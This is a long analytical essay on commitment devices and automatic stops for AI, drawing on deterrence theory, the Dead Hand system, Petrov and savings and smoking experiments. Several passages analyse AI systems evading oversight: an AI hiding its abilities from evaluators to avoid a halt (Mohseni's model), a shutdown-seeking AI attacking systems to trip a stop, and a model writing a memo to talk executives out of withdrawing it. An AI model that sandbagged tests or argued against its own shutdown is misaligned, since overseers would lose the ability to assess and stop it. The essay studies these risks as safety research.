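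The developers would have to make sure that every dangerous ability gave the system a way to get itself shut down. For instance, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the system about it. A system that gained free access to the internet could then visit the page at once, and one that could manipulate people could get someone to visit it. If this worked, a system skilled at persuasion would use that skill to get itself switched off, rather than to talk its overseers out of switching it off, which is the usual fear.

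Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who follow this plan will never create a dangerous AI, but the proof rests on four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner layer. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything more powerful. That system must choose to escape and press the switch immediately. The developers must stop building stronger systems once it presses the switch.

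This last assumption depends on what people do later, and nothing in the design enforces it. The developers would have a product that keeps switching itself off, and perhaps customers waiting for it. Conitzer worries that they would strengthen the inner layer and turn the system back on, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard unless they had first learned something that made it safe to continue. The system might also run for years before it found a way out, and by then people could depend on it so heavily that its sudden shutdown would be a disaster.

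An AI with the goal of being shut down could also undermine other tripwires. If its developers would shut it down for attacking a computer system, it would have a reason to attack one.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

Automatic stops have played a small part in practice. Perez took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental. Two language models from rival companies independently classified what had stopped the system in each of the remaining 1,213. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed before the final results.

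| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and built-in cutoffs were the rarest kind of stop. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, nobody could have stopped the system, usually for lack of legal authority. When the system acted with little human supervision, however, people mostly lacked a technical way to stop it. In the other 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. These incidents are the closest to the case of the three executives, but the data do not show whether anyone talked the people in charge out of acting.

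The 80% figure is not the chance that a dangerous AI system will keep running. The database mostly records things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop.

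The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the classification of five. Most of the incidents involve harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, where no company had promised to stop anything, so the figures don't measure how often such promises fail.

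### When a stop does harm

Stopping a system abruptly can cause the kind of accident the stop was meant to prevent. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction may release heat and pressure that the running process had kept under control. Plants therefore shut down in a planned sequence, and many have automatic systems that bring them to a safe state if a measurement crosses a limit. An AI agent acts through other software, so stopping it abruptly may leave orders half placed and scheduled tasks still running. A safe shutdown has to deal with these as well as with the model.

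The company in the virus example could plan such a sequence for its two hundred hospitals. Software could block all biology questions as soon as the model failed the test, move the hospitals to an older, safer model over the next few hours, and switch off the failed model by the end of the day. The company would need to rehearse the move. For comparison, American exchanges test their circuit breakers four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of the tests.

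Responses can also be graded to reduce the burden of false alarms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that an off switch for AI could have several levels, with halts of different lengths or for different kinds of activity. A first alarm could trigger only a one-day pause for an independent second test, and the model would be withdrawn only if it failed that test too. Most harmless models would then avoid withdrawal, but a dangerous one would occasionally return to use.

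A graded response lets persuaders argue for staying at the mildest level. The company can counter this by making the next step automatic too, so that the pause becomes a withdrawal unless the model passes the second test by a fixed date.

Someone may also set off a known trigger on purpose. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing it had caught. A rival or blackmailer might similarly try to get an AI model withdrawn, for example by sending in hundreds of false reports of dangerous answers.

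Overseers can make manipulation harder by choosing a trigger that is difficult to fake. The MWCB Working Group preferred an index of 500 companies to the price of any single traded product, because a temporary imbalance of orders could move one product enough to halt the whole market by mistake. A test that an outside evaluator runs under controlled conditions is harder to manipulate than a count of complaints. Complaints could still trigger an immediate test, so that a false report would create some work for the company but would not shut down its model. People or a capable AI system may also be able to disable an automatic mechanism, so overseers need to check regularly that it still works.

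## What deterrence theory adds: making the response known in advance

An automatic stop limits what anyone can gain by arguing after a tripwire fires. If people know about the stop beforehand, it may also discourage them from setting off the tripwire. Strategists call this *deterrence*, preventing an act by threatening a response to it. Nuclear war planners studied it closely because they relied on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

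### Threats that are costly to carry out

During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend West Berlin, although a war over the city could have destroyed American cities. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), explained why such a promise is hard to believe. After an attack, keeping the promise only adds to the defender's losses, so an enemy who understands this may expect the defender to back down.

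A regulator can have the same difficulty with an AI company. Suppose the company can wait until its new model has adequate safeguards or release it early. If the company releases early, the regulator can stop the model or let it run. By then hospitals are using the model and the evidence of danger is doubtful, so she would rather let it run. The payoffs below show how much each side values each outcome.

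| Company's move | Regulator's reply | Company's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | None needed | 2 | 3 |
| Releases early | Lets the model run | 3 | 1 |
| Releases early | Stops the model | −1 | 0 |

The company moves first, so it has to predict her reply. She gets 1 by letting the model run and 0 by stopping it, so the company expects her to let the model run. It therefore releases the model early, which gets the company 3 rather than 2 and leaves her with 1.

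Now suppose the legislature has already made the stop mandatory. An early release would get the company −1, so it waits, and the regulator gets 3. She gains from losing an option, and she never has to stop anything. Schelling recommended giving up the option to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. But the company has to learn of the law before it decides whether to release the model. If it doesn't, it will release the model, she will have to stop it, and she will get 0, which is worse than having no law.

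She could also stake her reputation by publicly promising to stop early releases. If she would lose 2 by breaking her word, letting the model run is worth −1 to her instead of 1, so she will prefer to stop it.

Schelling's most unusual remedy was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still choose to take a step, such as a naval blockade, that could lead to one by accident. The regulator could likewise refer every early release to an independent inspector whom she does not control and who stops 30% of the models. The company would then expect 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 from an early release, less than the 2 it gets by waiting. Any chance of a stop above 25% would deter it.

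By the same arithmetic, a company that expects to talk the regulator out of a stop more than 75% of the time will release its model early. Overseers known for giving in will therefore face more violations as well as more attempts to persuade them.

### Soldiers as a tripwire

A *tripwire force* is a body of troops too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to fight them. Schelling asked what the American garrison in Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would leave the American government no graceful way to avoid a wider war. A company relies on a similar mechanism when it publishes a safety promise and counts on public anger to make it keep the promise.

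Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that this mechanism is weak. The soldiers' deaths may not create much pressure to fight. Even if they would, an attacker may hope to win before reinforcements arrive and then hold a position too strong to be worth retaking. Strategists call such a quick conquest a *fait accompli*.

Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin gave his approval in April 1950, after Kim persuaded him that the war would be over within days. The invasion began in June. The tripwire force had failed to deter it, even though the United States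 proved willing to intervene on a large scale.

Other things besides troop numbers changed between the two decisions, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war. Stalin went on worrying about American intervention even after a speech in January 1950 in which the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Some people blame that speech for the war, but Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed it as a "smokescreen".

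Reiter and Poast also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have prevented the First World War. The German war planner Alfred von Schlieffen wrote in 1912 that a march through Belgium would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone, but would be very difficult if the British were there. Nobody can test whether such a force would have deterred Germany. The West Berlin garrison, the most famous example of a successful tripwire force, may not have deterred an attack either, because Soviet archives indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later planned to invade.

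Soldiers' deaths have also failed to cause wider wars. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its forces after losing soldiers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993.

Survey experiments also support this. Ward and Musgrave (2018), in *How do we know if U.S. troops...*, showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of imaginary invasions and asked about American intervention. They randomly varied 15 features of each scenario so they could estimate each feature's effect separately.

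| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the invaded country | No troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty | No treaty | about +5 |
| Success unlikely | Success almost certain | about −15 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

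In these scenarios the troops were present but the aggressor did not attack them. Musgrave and Ward then ran two more experiments in which it did. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports that such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave (2021), in *Broken Escalator?*, calls the effect "surprisingly modest".

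Survey respondents may react less strongly to deaths in an imaginary war than to real ones, and a president can go to war without waiting for the public to demand it. Other research is more favorable to forward deployments. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found in data since the Second World War that deterrence was stronger for allies that had a larger share of American forces on their territory, and weaker when more of those forces were nearby instead. This supports stationing troops with an ally, but it does not show that a token force is enough. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism allows even a small force to commit a government to respond.

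Reiter and Poast cite other surveys in which the public punishes a president much less for backing down from a threat when he explains why. This may be the most relevant finding for AI, because executives who break a safety promise will have an explanation too, and a persuasive model could help them write it. A reputational penalty meant to protect a commitment from persuasion therefore depends on an audience that can also be persuaded.

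Reiter and Poast recommend deploying a force that is itself large enough to hold off an attack. The equivalent for AI would be a mechanism that can stop the model, such as a permit that lapses, rather than one that only makes executives look bad if they fail to stop it.

### The price of a response nobody can cancel

A regulator who must stop every early release will sometimes stop a company by mistake. Suppose that, in the example, a company that is waiting as it should still triggers a stop with probability *e*, perhaps because of a faulty test. The regulator then gets an average of 3 × (1 − *e*) with the mandatory stop, compared with 1 without it, so she gains from the law as long as *e* is below two-thirds.

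Now suppose the response is a nuclear launch, which is worth −1,000 to her instead of 0. Her average is 3 × (1 − *e*) − 1,000 × *e*, so the commitment leaves her better off only if *e* is below about 0.2%. A response that does little damage when made by mistake can safely be far more automatic than one that does a lot.

The best-known attempt at automatic nuclear retaliation is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". The testimony about it is less clear than the popular version, in which a machine would launch the Soviet missiles by itself if an American strike killed the country's leaders. In 1993, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told an American interviewer that his team had designed an automatic trigger. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would detect an attack, and the system would launch command missiles if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. Two senior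 officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice, and according to Surikov it "was never realized". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, gives his account as a summary based on notes.

Rijmenants (2010) relates that Vitalii Kataev, another official interviewed for the same study, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles, which suggests that the Soviets did build it. A blog post on Daily Kos (2009) gives a third version, in which three or four officers in a deep bunker could order the launch, but only after checking that someone had switched the system on, that they had lost all contact with their commanders, and that sensors showed nuclear strikes. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it matches Surikov's account that the Soviets considered full automation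 and decided against it. If the officers existed, they would have acted only when their superiors could no longer reach them, so no superior could have talked them out of it.

The Soviet government did not announce the system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a character objects that a secret machine cannot deter anyone. A secret system could still have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch their missiles on a doubtful warning, if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths.

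Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a bunker south of Moscow received one doubtful warning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that tension was high at the time over new missiles in Europe. Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

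Pavel Podvig (2022), who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, doubts the legend that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command above Petrov's would have assessed this one. Podvig argues that even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command to make the forces ready to retaliate, and would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But Soviet witnesses disagree about the country's strategy. Surikov said that it was basically to strike first in a crisis, because informed leaders doubted that their systems would survive an attack.

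Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves the praise. The system's designers were proud that a computer rather than a person judged the signals, so insisting that the computer was wrong took courage. Petrov also could not know what would happen if he kept quiet.

Petrov's story is weaker support than it seems for leaving overseers free to override an alarm. He was judging a specific signal, and nobody with an interest in the answer was arguing with him, whereas the executives with the failed virus test faced arguments from a head of sales and in a memo from the model. If Podvig is right, the Soviet procedure also had a safeguard that did not depend on one man's judgement. A satellite alarm could set off only preparations, which commanders could reverse, and the irreversible step required different evidence.

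### What carries over to stopping an AI

A threat to stop a dangerous AI system is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because stopping the system prevents harm even if the threat deterred nobody, while retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack. If the regulator in the example were sure that the model was dangerous, stopping it might be worth 2 to her and letting it run −5, and the company would expect a stop without any law. She needs to bind herself for cases where the danger is uncertain or stopping the model would hurt her badly.

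Deterrence works only on someone who knows about the response and wants to avoid it. A company's executives usually do. A criminal who needs a model for one afternoon may not care whether the company withdraws it the next day. A model could learn about a published stop rule from its training data, but whether it would want to avoid being stopped depends on its goals, which nobody can yet determine reliably. Conitzer proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, and threatening to shut it down would give it a reason to break the rule.

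Once humans announce a tripwire, everyone also knows what to hide. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this mathematically, assuming humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. An AI gains *V* if it continues to run, and evaluators detect a hidden ability with probability *η*. The AI is better off hiding the ability if it loses less than (1 − *η*)*V* by doing so. For example, if continuing is worth 100 and evaluators catch 70% of the hiding, the AI is better off hiding when it loses less than 30 by doing so. When this condition holds and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their abilities, so the evaluation reveals nothing. If such AIs were common, humans would have reason to suspect even AIs that did badly on the test.

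In this model, even well-meaning AIs hide their abilities as long as they value continuing, so catching an AI hiding its abilities does not show that it has bad aims. The result assumes that the AI understands the rule and plans around it. Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this does not show that a model would do so because of a stop rule.

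Mohseni recommends that a decision to halt not depend on capability alone. An if-then commitment already partly meets this recommendation, because it lets a capable model keep running if the safeguards are in place. The model then loses less by revealing an ability. Its developer also loses less when an ability is found, and so may be less tempted to cut back on testing.

Overseers can also announce the response without revealing the whole test. To be deterred, a company must know that its model will be withdrawn if the model helps someone make a virus, but it doesn't need to know which questions will be on the test. Secrecy could let the overseers change the pass mark after seeing the result. They could prevent this by giving the questions and the pass mark to an outside evaluator before the test.

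### Threats and promises between governments

Governments might try to deter each other from building dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would have reason to do so whether the country was likely to keep control of its AI or to lose it, because either outcome could threaten their survival. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

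Sabotage is more like a safety stop than nuclear retaliation, because it is meant to happen before the harm and could be worth carrying out even if the threat of it had failed to deter. It also needs a trigger, and countries would have to agree on, or at least understand, what sort of project is threatening enough to set it off. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders (graded series of responses), more transparency about data centres, and building those centres far from cities. They class defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

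Stalin's calculation in 1950 suggests another weakness. A country that thought it could finish its AI before rivals noticed might go ahead even if it fully believed their threats. Rivals who feared this would want to act on early and uncertain signs. If they mistakenly attacked a harmless project, degrading its training run might be tolerable, but a missile strike could start a war.

Other researchers question the premises. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an AI that let one country dominate the rest would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates, an analyst they cite, thinks these conditions are unlikely to all hold. Estimates of how likely countries are to attack a rival's AI programme vary widely. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks and a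 co-author later dismissed trust between rivals without considering whether a country could earn it.

They examine how the United States could do this by making a credible commitment not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained overwhelming power through AI. They identify two main difficulties. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a much more powerful country could gain by breaking its promise, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough. Second, leaders may be replaced, or their aims may change as dominance comes within reach, so rivals can infer little about later behaviour even from a sincere promise.

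Reputation is a poor safeguard here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country that had been overpowered might not get the chance. So Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make aggression very difficult or impossible. These match Schelling's advice to give up the option to back down, but some of the most effective versions depend on technology that does not exist yet.

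Partial reassurance may be enough if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI could give any country such power, a 50% chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the country would then use that power aggressively. The combined risk is 6%. Persuading the rival that aggression is half as likely reduces the risk to 3%, which might be too low to justify a war.

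An AI company's promises have similar problems. A fine that would hurt the company while it is small may not matter once its model earns billions, and the executives who made the promise may have left by the time the company has to keep it.

### Committing while humans still have leverage

Mohseni applies the problem of shifting power to humans and AI. In the model, an AI that does not care about people shares resources with them only if it needs what they supply or they can inflict losses on it. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose half its output without their help, it is better off leaving them that much. If it would lose only 20%, it will leave them that much only if they can also inflict a loss of more than 10% of its potential output. Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less as it becomes more capable. Any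 fixed loss people can inflict will also matter less, because it will be a smaller share of what the AI can produce.

People in the model can halt the development of more capable AI before this happens. If they get 60 units now and expect only 40 from a later agreement with a stronger AI, they will halt, even if continuing would produce enough for both sides to gain. The AI could avoid the halt by promising them 70, but only if something would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

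Mohseni concludes that a device to enforce such promises is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage. Later, they would have to negotiate its terms from a weaker position, and an AI that could outthink the enforcers might escape it. The argument depends on treating humans and AI as two bargaining parties and on assumptions about how power will shift, which Mohseni states but does not claim to have proved. If AI remains a tool, people would instead be bargaining with whoever controls it.

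The advice to commit early also applies to ordinary companies. When the company in the virus example had three hospital customers, it could have signed contracts that let it withdraw the model within a day and required each hospital to keep a substitute ready. With two hundred hospitals depending on the model, those terms would be much harder to get.

Early commitments can go out of date, as Anthropic's capability thresholds did, but the means of stopping a model should go out of date more slowly than the reasons for stopping it. A contract that allows withdrawal within a day would still be useful if the company later replaced the virus test with a better one.

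## What experiments show about people who bind themselves

Unlike the company and the regulator in the deterrence examples, real people often fail to do what they have decided is best. Some accept penalties or restrictions to help them save money, stop smoking or exercise. Economists have tested these commitment devices in field experiments for more than twenty years, so the evidence on how they work is far better for individuals than for AI companies.

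### Present bias

The standard formula for time inconsistency comes from research on altruism between generations. The economist David Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to one person at different times:

value today = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is how well off the person is today, *u*₁ how well off tomorrow, and so on. The factor *δ* represents ordinary discounting, which reduces the weight of each further day by the same proportion. The factor *β* applies once, to everything after today. A person whose *β* is below 1 has *present bias*.

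Suppose that stopping a model does the three executives 6 units of harm on the day they do it and 10 units of good later. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *δ* be 1 and *β* be one half. The day before, the harm and the good both lie in the future and count for half, so stopping is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2, and the executives resolve to do it. On the day itself, the harm counts in full but the good still counts for half, so stopping is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1. They now prefer to keep the model running, although they have learned nothing new and nobody has argued with them.

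An immediate penalty of just over 1 would keep them to their plan. A penalty they expected to pay later would have to be more than 2, because later penalties also count for half.

Delay can also help a commitment hold. In Laibson's model, a person who sells an asset that is hard to turn into cash quickly, such as a house or a pension, has to wait one period for the money, so selling does not satisfy today's temptation to spend. Suppose the executives had already stopped the model, and any decision to restart it took effect only the next day. The cost and the benefit of keeping it off would then both lie in the future, so keeping it off would again be worth 2 to them. But the delay would not help if a memo convinced them that the benefit was much smaller than 10.

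### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

In an early field experiment, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) offered 710 current and former clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings amount of their choice. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only special attraction was the lock. Of these clients, 202 opened one.

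After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients chosen for the offer than in a control group. That was about 80% of what clients had in the bank at the start. But half of those who opened the account made no deposits after the first, and only 6 of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require deposits. Clients could also arrange automatic transfers into the account, but only two did, and many said they used their other accounts too little for this to be useful.

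A third group of clients received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a locked account. The average difference in savings between this group and the clients chosen for the offer was too uncertain to rule out chance. But compared with encouragement alone, the offer made clients 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher device on smokers in the same region. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 signed up.

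At a surprise test after a year, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, depending on how the researchers counted people who did not take the test. Only about 9% to 15% of the control group had stopped smoking, so this was a large improvement. It also lasted six months after the money was no longer at risk. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* points out that many of the smokers also had frequent visits from someone collecting their deposits, so the financial penalty may not have caused the whole improvement.

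Even so, 66% of those who signed up failed the six-month test, and they lost 277 pesos on average, roughly a tenth of a month's income. Some said they had at least cut down. The researchers trusted the surprise test more because smokers knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days. A company that knows the date of its quarterly virus test could also prepare its model to pass, so an outside evaluator might do better to choose the date without telling the company.

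### Penalties too weak to work

In both experiments the offer helped on average, but most people who accepted it fell short. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied why among 913 people on low incomes, also in Mindanao. John offered half of them an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two. Those who accepted chose their own penalty, above a minimum, which went to charity if they fell three deposits behind. John offered another quarter a locked account like the earlier one and used the rest as a control group.

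| Contract | Accepted the offer | Average effect of the offer | Signers who fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 50% never deposited again |
| Smokers' deposits (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 points more passed a test after a year | 66% failed the six-month test |
| Locked savings (John) | 42% | 148 pesos more saved by the goal date | 79% never deposited again |
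| Fixed deposits with a penalty (John) | 27% | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 55% defaulted |

The fixed deposits raised savings almost three times as much as the lock did, which suggests that a commitment works better if it requires an action than if it only prevents people from undoing one. But 63 of the 114 people who signed up for fixed deposits defaulted, typically losing about a day's wage.

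Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 made no deposit after the first. Emergencies such as illness and job loss hit households in the area at a rate of about 3% a week, so if they had been the main cause, defaults would have been rarer and spread over the whole savings period. John argues that people knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. About 80% of those who signed up had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

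The executives could make the same mistake. The penalty they need is 6 − 10*β*, or 1 when *β* is 0.5. If their *β* is 0.5 but they believe it is 0.55, they will choose a penalty of 0.5. On the day, stopping feels like a loss of 1 and carrying on costs them only 0.5, so they carry on and pay. They would have been better off with no penalty, because the model keeps running either way and they lose the money.

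A regulator could make the executives stop by requiring a minimum penalty slightly above 1. With a minimum of 0.75, they would still fail to stop and would incur a larger penalty.

John's model also explains why people who know themselves well may refuse a penalty. People with a lower *β* need a larger penalty, so they lose more when it is applied wrongly. Executives with a *β* of 0.1 would need a penalty of 5. Suppose they would owe it even if they rightly carried on after a false alarm. The penalty then gains them 10 − 6 = 4 when an alarm is real and loses them 5 when it is false, so they are better off without it if more than about 44% of alarms are false. Executives with a *β* of 0.5 would need a penalty of only 1, and could accept up to 80% false alarms.

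John measured how well people knew their own weakness by asking them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those who expected more temptation were less likely to sign up for the fixed deposits, but chose larger penalties if they did. The result about penalties comes from only 109 people.

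Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept the locked account, but in John's experiment present bias by itself did not predict who signed up. The two contracts may attract different people, because a lock can also protect savings from relatives who ask for money. Both studies also measured present bias with a few survey questions, which people may have answered carelessly.

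Strong penalties can work. John's review of earlier experiments includes one by Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target. They met the target 97% of the time. The researchers set the penalty, but the workers chose their own targets and kept them modest. An AI company could make a similarly modest promise, such as a one-day pause after a failed test, and accept a severe penalty for breaking it.

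### Choosing a commitment by mistake

Some people accept commitment devices that they have no reason to want. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they went a minimum number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only good reason to choose it was to make oneself go. When the minimum was 8 visits, 64% of members chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Members who received the 12-visit contract at random went about 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have.

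The researchers then offered the same people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of the people who had committed to going more also committed to going less. Nobody who is using a contract for self-control should want both. Carrera and colleagues found that neither misreading the offers nor inattention explained the result. They think many people had only a vague sense of what a contract was worth to them, and that some may tend to accept novel offers.

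The researchers estimated an average *β* of 0.55, but people believed theirs was 0.84 on average. An executive with those averages would be confident of stopping the model, expecting stopping to feel worth 8.4 − 6 = 2.4 on the day. It would actually feel worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, so the executive would carry on. When the researchers told gym members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, fewer chose to commit to going more.

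Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts lost an average of between about $8 and $19, even after counting the benefits of the extra exercise. Paying every member a small amount per visit would have produced the same increase in visits far more efficiently. The researchers caution that the results might differ for other contracts and other kinds of behaviour.

Many earlier studies had treated demand for commitment as proof that people understand their own weakness. Of the 33 that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, only 17 mentioned that people might sign up for other reasons. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, used tempting YouTube videos to examine whether people buy protection that they turn out not to need. Suchy and Toussaert (2025), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, registered a study of meal orders in which people give their preferences twice,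 by three different methods, to test how stable their answers are. A lack of demand for commitment does not prove that people have no such weakness either, because, as Ericson and Laibson observe, people can put the present first without wanting to bind themselves.

A company's signature on a safety pledge is weak evidence that it has thought about what keeping the pledge will require. It may have signed because somebody offered the pledge and refusing would have looked bad. Outsiders can learn more from the size of the penalty it accepted for breaking it.

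### When the later self argues back

The savers and smokers who changed their minds had little to gain from arguing, because the bank simply applied the rules. In medicine and gambling, someone may have to refuse a person who asks to be released from a promise.

People with an episodic illness, such as bipolar disorder, can write a psychiatric advance directive while they are well, saying how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis. A *Ulysses contract*, named after the sailor who had himself tied to the mast, also tells the doctors to go ahead even if the patient objects at the time. A patient in a manic episode may feel better than ever and argue fluently that there is nothing to treat.

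The doctors then have to decide whether the patient's objection comes from the illness or from a genuine change of mind. They cannot tell from the patient's argument alone, but they can look for signs the patient described in advance, such as several nights without sleep or sudden large purchases. Dutch law recognises these directives but requires a judge's approval before doctors treat an objecting patient under one.

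A patient who signs a Ulysses contract has usually been through earlier episodes, and knows the warning signs and how it feels to regret refusing treatment. The people who write a company's first stopping rule have no such experience. A Ulysses contract also takes away the patient's right to refuse treatment, which is a serious moral objection to it. Stopping a company's model doesn't override anyone's control over their own body, so enforcing a stop against later objections is easier to justify.

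Gamblers can ask casinos and betting sites to turn them away, which is called *self-exclusion*. Britain's Gamstop scheme blocks people from every licensed gambling website for a period they choose, between six months and five years, and they cannot cancel it early. They can still use unlicensed sites, and a gambler who has signed up to a casino's own scheme may get in if the staff do not recognise him.

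Breach rates for casino self-exclusion are hard to interpret because they count only the gamblers who admit to returning or are caught by staff. A low rate may mean that few people return or that few are detected. Casinos also earn money from the customers they have agreed to refuse. Similarly, an AI company that enforces its own stopping rule is responsible for catching its own breaches and could profit from them.

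### From individuals to organisations

None of these people faced an opponent who studied their weaknesses and changed tactics, whereas a model or a head of sales can try a new argument whenever the last one fails. If the penalty is just large enough to overcome present bias, an argument that makes stopping seem even slightly less beneficial will change the decision. With a penalty of 1, the executives will stop only if they still believe that stopping brings a benefit of at least 10. With a penalty of 3, they will stop as long as they believe the benefit is at least 6. With a penalty of 6, they would stop even if someone had convinced them that it would do no good, but they would also stop for every false alarm.

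In the experiments, the person who gave something up to keep the promise also received the benefit. When a company withdraws a dangerous model, most of the benefit goes to the public. If the company received only 1 of the 10 units of benefit, even executives with no present bias would see stopping as a net loss of 5, and would need a penalty of that size. A company that treats its problem as a lack of willpower may therefore choose a penalty far too small for its conflict of interest.

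Average results also mean less when a single failure can be catastrophic. A bank can be pleased with a product that raises total savings even if half its customers default. But if ten AI companies promise to withdraw dangerous models and four do, the other six companies' models are still running.

The savers could not talk the bank into returning a penalty, but a company can rewrite its own safety policy. It might try to prevent this by promising to pay an outside group $100 million if it ever keeps a dangerous model running. Laibson gives two reasons to doubt such arrangements. The parties can later renegotiate, and American courts generally enforce an agreed payment only if it reflects a loss the other side is likely to suffer, not if its purpose is to deter a breach. The outside group would lose little or nothing if the company broke its promise, so a court might well refuse to make the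 company pay.

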